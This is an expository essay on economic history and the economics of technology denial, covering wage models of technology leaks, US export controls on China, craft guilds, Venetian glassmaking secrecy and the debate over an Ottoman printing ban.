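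To get from goods to wages, suppose that one worker makes one unit of any good and that its price equals the worker's wage. Buyers purchase less of a good when its price rises relative to others. How much less depends on a substitution parameter *s* between 0 and 1, which is higher when goods are easier to replace with one another. Sales of a typical Northern good, relative to a typical Southern one, equal the wage ratio raised to the power −1/(1 − *s*). Multiplying this by *g*/*t* gives the demand for Northern workers relative to Southern ones, which must equal the actual ratio of workers. Solving for wages gives:

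Northern wage ÷ Southern wage = [(*g*/*t*) × (Southern workers ÷ Northern workers)]^(1 − *s*)

Suppose the South has four workers for every Northern one and *s* is 0.5. If *g* and *t* are both 5%, the Northern wage is twice the Southern wage. If the North halves the leak rate, *t*, to 2.5%, *g*/*t* doubles and the wage ratio rises to 2.83, an increase of about 41%. If goods are much easier to replace, with *s* at 0.9, halving the leak rate raises the ratio by only 7%.

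The leader's relative wage depends only on *g*/*t*, the rate of invention divided by the rate at which technology spreads to other countries. Doubling the rate of invention therefore raises that wage as much as halving the rate of spread, and a policy that halved both would leave it unchanged.

A higher relative wage may also barely raise the leader's living standards. In the example, halving the leak lets a Northern wage buy about 7% more goods and a Southern wage about 24% less, so most of the change in the ratio comes from the South getting poorer. Northern workers do best when the leak is just under 2% a year. Below that, high prices for goods the South could have made cheaply cost them more than they gain in wages. With no leak at all, they would be a third poorer than with a leak of 5%.

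### When invention responds to the leak

Krugman took the rates of invention and copying as given. Grossman and Helpman made them depend on companies' decisions. A Northern firm develops a product only if it expects enough profit before someone copies the product, and a Southern firm copies only if the profits will cover the cost of reverse engineering. In their model, a larger Northern workforce raises the North's relative wage, rather than lowering it as Krugman found, because the size of the workforce changes both rates.

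Faster leaks of technology can even help the leader. *Innovation, Diffusion, and Trade* (Eaton and Kortum 2006) shows that if trade barriers are not too high, faster diffusion moves research towards the country that does it better and raises relative wages there. *Globalization of Production and the Technology Transfer Paradox* (2008) finds something similar when the North invents and the South imitates. As long as the South has only a small part in production, expanding that part speeds up innovation and lowers Southern wages relative to Northern ones. A country that exports a lot and does much of the world's research may therefore gain less from denying others its technology than Krugman's formula suggests.

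### When only relative position counts

A government that expects a military contest may accept a loss at home if its rival loses more. In *Trade War and Technology Rivalry*, Ma, Wang and Zhu (2025) include this security motive in a model of trade between major economies. In the model, trade in goods spreads knowledge, and companies do more research when they can sell to a bigger market. Using patent citations, they estimate that 10% more trade between two countries increases the flow of knowledge between them by about 3%.

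They then modeled US controls on exports to China of goods with both civilian and military uses. Chinese companies in the affected industries did more research, but not enough to replace what they had been learning from imports. American companies lost customers and did less research. Real income fell by 0.39% in China and 0.06% in the United States. On these figures, the controls are worthwhile for the US government only if it would accept a loss of at least 0.15% of US real income to lower China's by 1%.

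Making a rival poorer does not necessarily put it further behind in technology. In a simplified version of the model with two identical countries and free trade, a small tax on one country's exports lowers the level of technology in both by the same proportion, so the gap does not change. Controls do more damage to the target if its own research responds weakly to the loss of imports and if trade normally spreads a lot of knowledge. A revised version, Ma, Wang and Zhu (2026), checks the model against the US controls on China and still finds that the controls slow progress in both countries.

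Ma and colleagues also calculated the best trade policy towards China under two aims. If the United States cares only about its own income, it should subsidise some exports to China, including computing and communications equipment, because a larger market pays for more American research. With the best tariffs and subsidies, US real income rises by 3.95% and China's by 6.49%. If the United States also wants China to be poorer, it should put prohibitive taxes on exports to China. American income then rises by 1.43% and China's falls by 1.05%. The security motive costs the United States about two and a half percentage points of income. (American income still rises because tariffs bring in revenue, which export bans do not.)

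A related model in Bai, Jin and Lu's *Technological Rivalry and Optimal Dynamic Policy in an Open Economy* suggests that a government has reasons to influence when and in which industries its rival innovates, as well as how fast. For example, a promise about future trade policy can affect what foreign companies research today.

### Lost sales and substitution

In models like these, whether the rival replaces the blocked technology depends on assumptions about how research responds. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measures that response after a 2007 US rule restricted exports to China of civilian goods with military uses. It compares Chinese companies that had relied on restricted goods with companies that had relied on goods the rule narrowly excluded. The affected companies sharply cut their imports of the restricted goods and raised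 research spending by 49.1% and patenting by 41.3%. Patents in related technologies rose by 65.1%. More patents do not prove that the companies replaced what they had lost, and Ma and colleagues' model implies that they probably did not at first. Still, the rule gave Chinese companies a strong reason to develop their own technology.

Other suppliers can also replace the lost supply. *A Model of the Chip War* (Park 2021) shows formally that a government that cuts off supply at a chokepoint encourages less productive firms to enter the market. Unless almost all existing and new suppliers cooperate, the sanction helps foreign firms and harms domestic ones.

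Export controls reduce the sales of the companies that maintain the lead. *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them* (Bloomfield and Gordon, 2026) cites Federal Reserve research which found that chip controls cut the market value of US companies by more than $150 billion. Market value is a better measure of the cost than one year's lost sales because it reflects the profits investors expect in future. In 1960 the federal government paid for 65% of American research and development, so it could make up for lost exports with grants and purchases, but by 2024 its share had fallen to 19%.

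Bloomfield and Gordon argue that losing Chinese orders can reduce chipmakers' output and research in the long run, because companies plan new factories and research around the size of their future market. They accept the objection that chipmakers already sell everything they can produce, so in the short run lost orders lower prices without reducing output or research. They propose tax credits to offset the lost sales. The credits would shift the loss to taxpayers but could keep research going. Ma and colleagues' results lend this some support. In their model, the case for subsidising exports to China is much weaker if the government can subsidise American industry directly.

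### When denial pays

A country gains from denying a technology to others if the delay this causes is worth more than the profit on lost sales plus the lead it later loses as they turn to substitutes.

Suppose each year of lead is worth $10 billion to a country. An export ban delays its rival by three years, which is worth $30 billion. The country's companies lose $20 billion in profits. The ban also leads the rival to build an industry it would not otherwise have built, so the rival catches up on the next generation of machines two years sooner. That costs the country another $20 billion. In total, the ban costs the country $40 billion and gains it $30 billion, even though it delays the rival as planned.

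Smuggling would worsen the result by shortening the delay. Export controls alone do not let a government check where goods go after the sale, a gap that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) identifies in the US rules on AI chips.

The ban would be worthwhile if the three years of delay mattered more than the years lost later. If each year of delay were worth $15 billion, the three years would be worth $45 billion, more than the same $40 billion cost. *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, describes a disagreement about AI that depends on this timing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued for strong controls because he expected extremely powerful AI as early as 2026 or 2027. The technology analyst Ben Thompson has questioned whether controls would work if progress takes a decade or longer, because China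 could build its own chip industry in that time.

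## Did guilds hold back competitors and new techniques?

Craft guilds limited competition for longer than any modern company or export ban has. They reappeared in European towns from about 1100, and several states did not abolish them until the 1860s. A craft guild was an association of master artisans in one trade, such as weaving or shoemaking. In most towns, people needed the guild's licence to practise the trade independently.

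According to Ogilvie's *The Economics of Guilds*, such a licence allowed only members of a weavers' guild to weave and sell certain fabrics, buy the yarn, hire the spinners, and use the looms and bleaching fields. The guild could therefore raise the price of cloth and hold down what its members paid for yarn and labour. Its rights applied in the town and often in the surrounding countryside.

To become a master, a young man usually served several years as an apprentice, worked for wages as a journeyman, and submitted a "masterpiece" for judgment. Most guilds refused women (except masters' widows), Jews, migrants, people born outside marriage and anyone who could not pay the fees. In Paris, masters made up at most 5% of the population.

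### Who gained from the monopoly?

A guild needed a court's help to stop a villager from selling nails, and a ruler found it hard to tax thousands of small workshops. Ogilvie argues that guilds and rulers therefore helped each other. Masters gave the authorities a share of their monopoly profits through gifts, loans and help with collecting taxes, and in return the authorities punished outsiders who competed with them. In 1742 a town court jailed a villager's wife for dealing in foreign nails after the local nailsmith complained. Courts could punish customers too. In 1662 a Bohemian court fined three villagers for buying cheap clothes from tailors outside the guild.

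The arrangement lasted because many people each lost a little while a few masters and officials gained a lot. Every year between 1598 and 1760, one German weavers' guild spent as much on lobbying and disputes as a master earned in 115 days, a small sum when split among all the masters.

Guilds also opposed techniques that threatened their members' incomes. A fourteenth-century Catalan writer warned that a shoemaker whose new tools let him make 70 shoes a day, while others made 20, would ruin 100 or 200 shoemakers. Many guilds fought the ribbon frame, which wove several ribbons at once. Banning the frame at home did not protect the old trade from cheap ribbons woven on it in the Netherlands and Basel, so most European governments ended up blocking those imports.

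### Guilds as training schools

Epstein (1998), in *Craft Guilds, Apprenticeship, and Technological Change in Preindustrial Europe*, argues that guilds existed mainly to make training possible. A master spends time and materials on a beginner and recovers them only if the apprentice stays after becoming useful. The apprentice may work for years at low wages for a master who teaches him nothing. Guilds enforced the agreement on both sides, and Epstein calls them "cost sharing rather than price-fixing cartels".

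In Epstein's account, the spread of new techniques was largely unintended. Skilled workers who moved between towns carried their methods with them, and guild privileges could give an inventor a temporary monopoly. Epstein thinks the guilds' own monopolies were often weak. In Vienna in 1736, only 32% of more than 10,000 master artisans belonged to a guild.

He also asks why rural industry did not drive guilds out of business if guilds were so backward. He answers that rural producers used more new techniques than they created, and that guilds disappeared only because states abolished them. Epstein (2006) later points out that invention surged in the eighteenth century under institutions not very different from those of 1300, so guilds alone cannot explain why invention had been slow before.

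de la Croix, Doepke and Mokyr (2017), in *Clans, Guilds, and Markets*, also treat guilds as one of the institutions through which masters passed tacit knowledge to apprentices. They argue that better institutions for creating and spreading such knowledge helped Western Europe pull ahead of other regions.

### Evidence that could separate the two accounts

In two French guilds, most new masters had not completed a guild apprenticeship, which is evidence against the view that guilds were mainly training schools. In the mid-eighteenth century, fewer than half of the new masters in the Paris goldsmiths' guild had completed the training. A quarter had bought special "privileges", and a third were masters' sons who had served no apprenticeship. Among the Rouen ribbon-makers, fewer than a tenth of new masters had come through a guild apprenticeship.

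Training does not justify the guilds in many trades, because private contracts between masters and apprentices worked without them, and guilds pursued unlicensed competitors whose work customers were happy to buy. Travel by journeymen is also weak evidence for Epstein's argument. The Low Countries and England did not require it and were among the most inventive places in Europe, while the German and Austrian lands required it and were among the least inventive.

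Epstein and Ogilvie also disagreed about whether guilds restricted access to training. The guilds in the German worsted industry that Ogilvie had studied imposed apprentice quotas in 1611 and later tightened them. But according to *the trouble with guilds*, an online essay on the dispute, Epstein argued that masters in that industry could take as many apprentices as they liked.

The best evidence on new techniques comes from comparing the same industry with and without guilds. Ogilvie points out that England's mechanical inventions spread in towns such as Manchester and Birmingham, which had no guilds. Those towns may have had other advantages, so a comparison within one region is more convincing. In Normandy in 1782, small guild-free enclaves held 85% of cotton manufacturing and all of the paper, glass and chemical industries.

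Guild monopolies may have been harmful despite the low membership in Vienna. In 1706, illegal wigmakers in Paris were paying guild officials bribes worth one or two years of a journeyman's wages. Joining the Parisian grocers' guild in the sixteenth century cost about nine years' wages. Such large payments to obtain or evade guild privileges suggest that the privileges were enforced.

In *The European Guilds* (2019), Ogilvie assembled thousands of observations of guild behaviour over roughly eight centuries. She again found that guilds passed on some useful techniques but blocked others that threatened their members, and that the gains went mainly to masters and rulers. Her counts have their own bias toward cases of blocking, because a dispute over a forbidden loom left court papers, while a journeyman who taught his new master a better dye usually left no record. Even so, Ogilvie is more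 convincing on who gained and on the overall effect on invention. Epstein is right that guilds were porous and that many skilled people learned their trades inside them.

### Did guilds protect customers?

Guild masters said they excluded outsiders to protect the public from bad work. Jean-Baptiste Colbert, Louis XIV's minister, ordered all French crafts to form guilds to "close the door to the ignorant". This argument has some merit because a buyer in a distant town cannot easily judge the quality of cloth and may rely on a guild's seal. But Epstein notes that city authorities or merchant associations could provide the same assurance, as they did in Douai and Milan.

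Ogilvie adds that buyers need to know the quality of cloth, but that this does not require banning cheap cloth. In 1661 a German guild refused to seal the cloths of one of its own members, Jacob Zeyher, complaining both that they were terrible and that he sold them very cheaply. Zeyher answered that his customers in Offenburg wanted them that way.

Guilds also punished their own members too lightly to deter bad work. One German inspector reported in 1660 that anyone who criticised the careless sealing of cloth made enemies. In the West Riding of Yorkshire, no guild inspected the cloth, and merchants checked it themselves when they bought it. The region built Europe's most successful worsted industry on this cheap cloth. Defenders of modern licensing rules also say the rules protect the public, and it is fair to ask whether a rule informs customers or only reduces their choices.

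### Market size and resistance

In *Resistance to Technology Adoption* (2013), Desmet and Parente use market size to explain both the rise and the decline of guilds. In their model, a firm considers adopting a machine that would make its workers' special skills unnecessary, and the workers decide whether to organise against it.

Suppose the machine costs 100 to install and saves 1 on every unit the firm makes. Defeating a guild, by going to court, paying off workers or moving to the countryside, costs another 200.

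| Units the firm sells | Gain from the machine before any fight | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | –20 | The firm does not want the machine, so no guild forms |
| 200 | 100 | The firm wants the machine but cannot afford the fight, so a guild forms and blocks it |
| 400 | 300 | The firm can pay for the fight and adopts the machine, so a guild is useless |

Guilds therefore appear only when firms sell between 100 and 300 units. Firms grow with the market because a larger market supports more competing products. Customers can then switch more easily, which pushes prices closer to costs, so each firm must sell more to cover its fixed expenses. A larger firm may have more workers to pay off, but it still wins eventually if paying them off costs less per unit than the machine saves. If the payoff cost 0.5 per unit instead of a flat 200, the firm would win once it sold more than 200 units.

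Workers may also keep the machine out for longer than is good for the country. In some of Desmet and Parente's simulations, a market of a given size can end up either with guilds blocking the machine in every industry or with every firm using it. The average household is better off when every firm uses the machine, so a government can help by outlawing guilds.

A 1541 census of the Flemish town of Oudenaarde fits this idea. Tailors, shoemakers and bakers, who served the local market under strict guild rules, employed one or two apprentices each. Tapestry masters, who sold abroad, employed about 30 people on average and also hired workers in the countryside.

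To test the model more widely, Desmet and Parente used a database of 1,385 guilds in 55 Italian cities from the fourteenth to the nineteenth century, with population as a proxy for market size. They estimated that the chance of a city having at least one guild rose with population and then fell, as the model predicts. Until the mid-eighteenth century, cities without guilds had about 10,000 people on average and cities with guilds about 35,000. By 1825, cities without guilds were larger on average.

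The evidence for the falling half of the curve is weaker. In the estimate based on half-century averages, the chance of having a guild peaks at about 58,000 inhabitants, and few Italian cities were larger than that. The fall is also statistically uncertain in several estimates that follow the same cities over time. Populations are known only about once a century, so Desmet and Parente filled in the years between by assuming steady growth.

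Governments abolished 90% of the guilds for which the database records a cause of disappearance. The Kingdom of Naples did this in 1821 in small and large cities alike, and France abolished guilds in the Italian territories it conquered. Desmet and Parente reply that governments could do so only because growing markets had already weakened the guilds. That may be true, but whether France conquered a territory is a poor indicator of the size of its markets.

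The test has two further problems. The database records whether a city had a guild, not whether the guild blocked anything. The model also treats guilds as workers facing an employer, like trade unions, whereas real guild members were the masters who owned the workshops. A master who opposed a machine was usually trying to stop another master from using it. On VoxEU, an economics website, Desmet and Parente recommend freer trade as an indirect way to weaken groups that block innovation. This advice depends on the falling half of the curve.

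### Did the scribes of Paris delay printing by 20 years?

Writers on resistance to technology often repeat the claim that the Paris scribes' guild kept printing out of the city for 20 years. The blog wiser today (2011) includes it in a list of inventions that vested interests opposed.

Printing cannot have reached Paris 20 years late. Johannes Gutenberg established his press in Mainz in about 1450, and Paris had a press by 1470, so a 20-year delay would mean that Paris would otherwise have had printing as soon as Gutenberg did. According to the Swiss National Museum's *Book Printing in Europe* (2017), printing reached Cologne in the mid-1460s, Basel and Rome in 1467, Venice in 1469, Nuremberg and Paris in 1470, and London in 1477. The first press outside the German lands opened in 1465 at Subiaco, near Rome, according to EHNE, an online encyclopedia of European history. Paris got its press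 five years after Subiaco and one year after Venice.

The best argument for some delay is that the French king sought the technique early. *The Gutenberg Parenthesis* (2025), an episode of the podcast *History of the Germans*, recounts that he sent a man to Mainz in 1458 to spy on printing. Paris had no press until twelve years later. But printing spread mainly when trained Germans moved, and many of them left Mainz only after troops sacked the city in 1462. Most went first to other German towns.

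In Paris, the copyists' associations did oppose the first printing press, but they failed to stop it. Johann Heynlin, a former rector of the university, and Guillaume Fichet, who taught rhetoric there, were unhappy with the copyists' mistakes and brought three German printers to the Sorbonne, the university's theological college. The press's first book, a collection of model Latin letters, was published in 1470 (History of Information, *Heynlin & Fichet Establish the First Press in France*). In 1473 the king granted one of the printers, Ulrich Gering, the right to print and sell books.

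Printing also had an opponent in Venice, Filippo de Strata, a friar on the island of Murano. Engelsberg Ideas' *The war against printing* describes how he asked the Doge in 1473 or 1474 to ban the press, partly because printers were putting scribes out of work. The Doge did not ban it, and by 1500 Venice had produced more than 4,000 printed editions. Some rich buyers preferred manuscripts, so scribes kept finding work for decades and had less reason to keep fighting the press. The Paris guild may have delayed printing by a few months or even a few years, but there is no record that it did.

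### Venice and its glassmakers

Filippo's island, Murano, was also home to Europe's most admired glassmakers. In 1291 Venice had ordered the glass furnaces out of the city and onto the island. The move is usually explained as a precaution against fire, but it also put the makers in one place, where officials could watch them. Later laws forbade them to work abroad, with penalties that included fines, prison and the loss of guild rights. Stories that the Republic regularly sent assassins after runaways are much harder to document.

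In Venice, the guild and the state both tried to keep techniques from foreigners, the masters to protect their rents and the Republic to protect an export industry. The techniques depended on the makers' skill of hand and eye, so keeping them from foreigners meant keeping the makers at home. Epstein quotes a French official, Trudaine de Montigny, who observed in 1762 that crafts never pass from one nation to another in writing.

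Venice's laws did not keep all its glassmakers from working abroad. By 1575 one Venetian, Giacomo Verzelini, had a royal licence to make Venetian-style drinking glasses in London. The guild in Altare, a glassmaking town near Genoa, however, let masters work abroad for a fee.

Large, clear mirrors were harder to copy than drinking glasses, and in the 1660s French nobles were still spending heavily on Venetian ones. Colbert had the French ambassador in Venice secretly recruit mirror makers. The first reached Paris in 1665, where a new company with royal privileges employed them on high pay. Venetian diplomats traced them and offered pardons if they returned. The workers quarrelled among themselves and hid their methods from their French colleagues. Two died early in 1667, and people suspected poison, though nobody proved it. Most of the others soon went home.

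Venice had recovered its workers but not its lead in mirror-making. Glassmakers in Normandy were already blowing good mirror glass, and France banned Venetian mirrors in 1672. French workshops supplied the Hall of Mirrors at Versailles, finished in 1684. A few years later French makers learned to cast glass on a flat table, which made larger sheets than blowing could. Ogilvie records that the Venetian state eventually blocked imports of French mirrors to protect the Murano guild.

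It is unclear how much of the delay Venice's laws caused, since the skill was hard to learn even with a teacher. The recruits' own secrecy may have protected Venice at least as well as its penalties did. Neither could protect Venice from a better method, which the French found only after they had built their own industry.

### Lobbying after the guilds

In *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion* (2005), Comin and Hobijn looked for the effects of similar resistance in modern industry, using data on 20 technologies in 23 leading industrial countries over 215 years. Lobbying is hard to observe directly, and countries with bad governments adopt technology slowly for many other reasons, so Comin and Hobijn compared two kinds of technology in the same countries.

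Makers of an old product gain little from lobbying against a new one that is vastly better, because customers will switch even if regulation makes it more expensive. The Bessemer process made five tons of steel in half an hour, while the older crucible method needed two weeks to make 50 pounds. Steamships, by contrast, were only 20% faster than the best sailing ships as late as 1893, so a modest barrier could keep sailing ships in business. (By this reasoning the Paris scribes had little chance. One humanist boasted that 20 printers could produce more books in a month than 100 copyists in a year, which would make each printer at least 60 times as productive.)

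Lobbying also requires politicians who are easy to persuade. Comin and Hobijn expected to find them in countries that were undemocratic or under military rule, had weak courts, or had a legislature free to pass what it liked. If lobbying matters, these conditions should slow technologies with a close older rival more than technologies without one. Suppose military rule delays a technology with no close rival by two years and one with a close rival by seven. The two years might reflect poverty or bad schools, which could delay any technology. Comin and Hobijn would attribute the other five to lobbying.

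In Japan, after the military took control of the government in 1932, domestic telephone producers who feared foreign competitors lobbied for limits on foreign ownership. Japan had nearly caught up with France in telephones per person, but then fell behind again until about 1960, while its use of telegrams stayed high. The war must explain some of that gap.

Across the full sample, all four political conditions had the predicted effect. The estimated effect of lobbying equalled about half of the variation between countries in the spread of technologies with a close rival. Results were similar when Comin and Hobijn counted only old industries with high fixed costs, whose few large producers could organise more easily.

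Half is probably too precise for such indirect evidence. The result for the courts disappeared in several stricter tests. When Comin and Hobijn relied only on changes within countries over time, the legislature's freedom still had a clear effect, but the effects of democracy and military rule shrank by about half. The method also assumes that only lobbying makes politics matter more for technologies with close rivals. Cars, telephones and televisions have close rivals, but a military government may hold back such consumer goods simply because it wants the steel and the money for its army.

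The data do not cover workers' resistance well either, because industrial robots are the only labour-saving technology in the sample. The method also does not detect rulers who block a technology to stay in power, since they need no lobbyist. The better a railway or a printing press works, the more such a ruler may fear it.

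## Did Ottoman and Qing rulers suppress new technology?

The Ottoman sultans, and the Qing emperors who ruled China from 1644 to 1912, are the usual examples of rulers who kept out inventions to protect their power. Both mainly suppressed technology among their own subjects. They had no lead over rivals to protect in printing or railways, because Europeans were ahead in both. Popular accounts also overstate what the rulers did. The famous Ottoman ban on printing may never have existed, and the Qing emperor who kept good guns from most of his army had a Jesuit priest cast hundreds of cannon for him.

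### The missing ban on printing

Nobody has found the two decrees that are said to have banned printing in Arabic characters, the script of Ottoman Turkish. In the standard story, Sultan Bayezid II issued the ban in 1485 and his son Selim I renewed it in 1515, with death as the penalty. *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (Schwartz 2017) treats the ban as a rumour that began in early modern Europe, spread to Ottoman writers in the nineteenth century and came to be accepted as fact among historians in the twentieth.

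André Thevet, a French priest who had lived in Constantinople around 1549, is the first person known to have published the story of an Ottoman ban. He wrote in 1584 that Bayezid had forbidden the Turks in 1483 to use printed books and that Selim had confirmed the order. Later versions give a different date and say the ban was on printing books, not using them. According to Schwartz, whose explanation Leber reports in *Dealing with Printing in Sixteenth-Century Constantinople*, the story appealed to Thevet's readers because European scholars blamed the Ottomans for the loss of precious Greek manuscripts, and a sultan who banned books fitted that complaint.

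The lack of a surviving decree proves little by itself, because the Ottoman archives hold no edicts from before 1553. The sultans' actions are more informative. In 1483, the year of the supposed ban, Bayezid accepted a printed Italian geography as a gift from Florence. Ten years later, Jewish refugees opened a press in his capital and praised him by name in their first book. But Thevet's account of the ban mentions only Turks, so neither event rules out an order that applied to Muslims.

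Murad III's 1588 decree is harder to reconcile with the story. Two Italian merchants had complained that people were seizing their printed books in Arabic, Persian and Turkish. Murad ordered his officials to protect the trade and make buyers pay the proper price. He is unlikely to have done this if his Muslim subjects faced death for using the books. The text survives because the Medici press in Rome, which sold such books, printed it at the back of an Arabic edition of Euclid. The press had a commercial reason to advertise the order, but it would have been reckless to print a forged one in a book meant for sale in the sultan's own empire.

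### Who printed, and in what script

Printing was fairly common in the Ottoman Empire, though not among Muslims. Leber counts more than 460 titles from Jewish presses in the sixteenth century, 280 of them from Constantinople. In 1567 Abgar Dpir, an Armenian printer trained in Venice, opened a press in Constantinople and issued five books in two years. When the authorities acted against a Christian press, another Christian group had usually complained. Sabev (2025), in *The Müteferrika Press*, describes how Jesuits backed by the French embassy convinced the court in the 1620s that a Greek press was hostile to Islam. Janissaries, the sultan's standing infantry, then attacked the press.

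Printing in Arabic characters came later. Christians in Aleppo printed religious books in Arabic from 1706 to 1711. *Did the Ottomans Print Arabic-Script Texts Before the 18th Century?* (2025) describes receipts for the poll tax on non-Muslims that were printed from blocks in the 1690s. The government may have ordered them as part of a tax reform, or forgers may have made them.

The first Muslim-run press opened in Istanbul in the 1720s under İbrahim Müteferrika, a Hungarian convert to Islam. He wrote a treatise on the benefits of printing in 1726 and received a licence from Ahmed III the next year. The chief religious jurist approved the project on condition that educated men check the proofs. The licence covered dictionaries, history, medicine, astronomy, geography and logic, and excluded religious law, theology, the traditions of the Prophet and commentary on the Koran. Müteferrika printed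 17 books, the first in 1729, and stopped in 1742. Istanbul's Muslim printers produced only 16 more by the end of the century.

Even if no decree kept Muslims from printing before 1727, something else may have. Two travellers, Pierre Belon in the 1540s and Kryštof Harant in the 1590s, wrote that Jewish printers in Constantinople could not use Arabic or Turkish. Leber discounts both because they also claimed that these printers worked in Latin and several European languages, and no such books from that period are known. Jacob Roman, a Jewish book collector, is a better witness because he wanted to print a book partly in Arabic himself. He wrote in 1634 that he would have to set the Arabic in Hebrew letters, since "the Turks do not want" Arabic type.

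The 1727 licence is weak evidence that printing had been banned. Some historians read Ahmed's promise that printing would be "unveiled like a bride and will not again be hidden" as the lifting of a ban, but the licence mentions no earlier ban, as one would expect if it were ending one. In it, Ahmed complained that wars had destroyed books and that copyists had grown careless.

### Why guns and not books?

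Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin (2010), in *The Political Economy of Mass Printing*, ask why the Ottoman state adopted guns within decades but waited nearly three centuries to approve printing in its own language. They start from the fact that a ruler collects more tax when people accept his right to rule. Soldiers can secure that acceptance by force and religious scholars by persuasion. For example, the chief jurist of Süleyman I ruled that the tithe could lawfully be as much as half the harvest instead of a tenth.

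The scholars' influence depended on how they taught. A student read a text aloud to a teacher, who questioned him and then authorised him to pass it on. Cheap books would have let people learn without a scholar, which would have weakened the scholars' influence over the public and reduced the sultan's tax revenue. This argument resembles Acemoglu and Robinson's political replacement effect, except that the ruler loses revenue rather than power.

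In the model, some uses of a technology raise output more than others, and the ruler limits how productive the permitted uses can be. Let *q* be output as a multiple of output without printing, and let *g* measure how fast printing weakens his legitimacy. His revenue is proportional to *q* × e^(−*gq*), so each additional 1% of the original output shrinks the share he can collect by about *g* per cent. Suppose unrestricted printing would double output, an exaggeration that keeps the arithmetic simple, and that he collects 100 without printing.

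| Damage to legitimacy (*g*) | Revenue if he allows all printing | Best policy | Revenue under that policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 134 | Allow everything | 134 |
| 0.8 | 90 | Allow only uses that raise output by up to 25% | 102 |
| 1.2 | 60 | Ban printing | 100 |

The ruler bans the press whenever *g* is above 1, because any gain in output then loses him more tax than it brings in. If *g* is low enough, he allows every use. In between, he allows uses up to the point where output reaches 1/*g*.

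Guns raised both output and the share of it that the sultan could collect. Conquest brought new taxpayers, and soldiers, who did much of the tax collecting, could use firearms to compel payment. The Ottomans learned of guns in the 1380s, and most janissaries carried them by the middle of the sixteenth century. *Guns and Books* (Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin, 2009), an earlier version of the argument, adds that the sultans feared revolt, so they welcomed guns in their own army but tried to ban them among the general public. However, they also hired armed irregulars for their campaigns, and late in the sixteenth century some of these men joined uprisings in Anatolia after their service ended.

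European rulers had less to fear from printing, according to the model, because they depended less on the Church. Universities had been producing books outside the monasteries since the thirteenth century, and a printer whom one prince expelled could move to the territory of another. (The comparison also uses the story that the Paris scribes delayed printing for 20 years, which the dates of the first presses contradict.)

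### Does the model need a ban?

Coşgel and colleagues concede that nobody has shown the edict to be authentic, but argue that some severe restriction must have existed anyway. Their model does not require a written decree, because a sultan could discourage printing by making it known that he would refuse permission. It does require that someone asked for permission, or wanted to ask but feared refusal. If no Muslim wanted a press before Müteferrika, the sultans' calculations about legitimacy made no difference.

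There is some evidence that people did ask to introduce printing. Luigi Marsigli, an Italian count who first visited Constantinople in 1679, wrote that Christians and Jews had proposed it for profit. He denied that any law forbade printing, and said that the Turks had refused because they did not want to deprive the city's 90,000 copyists of a living. *Printing banned by Islam?* (Pearse 2009) concludes that there was plainly a ban in practice, whatever its legal form. That goes a little too far, since Marsigli does not say who refused or with what authority. Still, the refusal he describes makes him a weaker source for the argument that there was no ban.

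The writer Joseph von Petrasch reported in 1747 that a plan for a printing press under Mehmed IV (reigned 1648–1687) had failed because scribes and scholars opposed it. Müteferrika, who was closer to the matter, blamed a lack of people who knew the craft. But he was asking the sultan for a favour at the time, so he had good reason not to accuse the government of obstruction.

The model best fits the licence of 1727. Ahmed allowed useful secular books but excluded exactly the subjects on which religious scholars' authority rested, as a ruler in the middle row of the table would. The model fits the supposed bans less well. Coşgel and colleagues suggest that the sultans had seen Protestant reformers use the press against the Church, but the Reformation began in 1517, after both dates given for the bans.

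Coşgel and colleagues also don't fully explain why the policy changed when it did. They argue that by the eighteenth century a few families had captured the top religious posts, corruption had damaged the scholars' reputation, and provincial notables had become a second source of support for the sultan. Half of the 58 chief jurists appointed between 1708 and 1839 came from 11 families. These changes were gradual, so they could explain a licence in 1680 or 1780 about as well as one in 1727.

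Not all religious scholars were hostile to printing. *Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition* (Başaran 2023) shows that three judges and the head of a dervish lodge supervised Müteferrika's proofs, and that scholars were among those who revived the press after his death. The sultan may have won their consent by leaving religious books to the copyists. That would fit the model, but it would make the scholars partners in a bargain rather than a class whose power printing was about to destroy. After rebels overthrew Ahmed III in 1730, the press kept working under his successor.

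### Scribes, readers and type

If the sultan was protecting copyists from printing, as Marsigli claimed, the case resembles the guild disputes of western Europe. Marsigli's figure of ninety thousand copyists is probably greatly exaggerated, but even a tenth as many out of work in the capital would have worried a sultan, so the economic and political explanations overlap. However, Başaran finds that calligraphers used their skills in the nineteenth-century printing houses and helped make printed books attractive to people used to manuscripts. Giovanni Battista Donado, a Venetian envoy who also visited in the 1680s, denied that the sultan was protecting the scribes. He thought the Turks feared that contact with Christians would profane their texts.

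There is stronger evidence of weak demand for printed books. The Medici press printed Arabic editions of Avicenna's medical textbook, a geography and Euclid in the 1590s. Sabev cites an eighteenth-century inventory that still listed 810, 1,129 and 1,967 unsold copies, respectively. The French scholar Antoine Galland, who was in Istanbul in the 1670s, saw the printed Avicenna go unsold at a bookseller's even though it was priced far below a manuscript. Few people could read, perhaps 2 or 3% even around 1800. *The Order and Disorder of Communication*, a history of Ottoman pamphlets, stresses that the Ottomans knew about printing and chose to circulate their writing in handwritten copies.

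Coşgel and colleagues reply that demand for printed books was low but not absent, and that the Koran would have sold as Bibles did in Europe when few people there could read. Leber's evidence partly supports them. Ottoman Jews, Armenians and Greeks mostly bought prayer books, scripture and religious law, so a Muslim press barred from printing religious books was shut out of its largest market. The restriction therefore caused some of the weak demand that Müteferrika faced. However, Muslims objected to European printed Korans that were full of mistakes, and seized or destroyed some of them.

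Nemeth (2022), in *Overlooked*, explains both the Ottoman reluctance to print and its end. Arabic letters join and change shape depending on their neighbours, so a typesetter needs many more pieces of type than for Latin and must fit them together well. The results looked crude beside a good manuscript. Even the Medici type, cut by one of the best punchcutters in Europe, did not win over Muslim readers. The German traveller Carsten Niebuhr noticed in the 1760s that Arabs especially valued the way a writer joined the letters and disliked European printed books because they lacked this. A printer would also have had to bring in equipment and skilled workers, then tie up money in paper until hundreds of copies sold.

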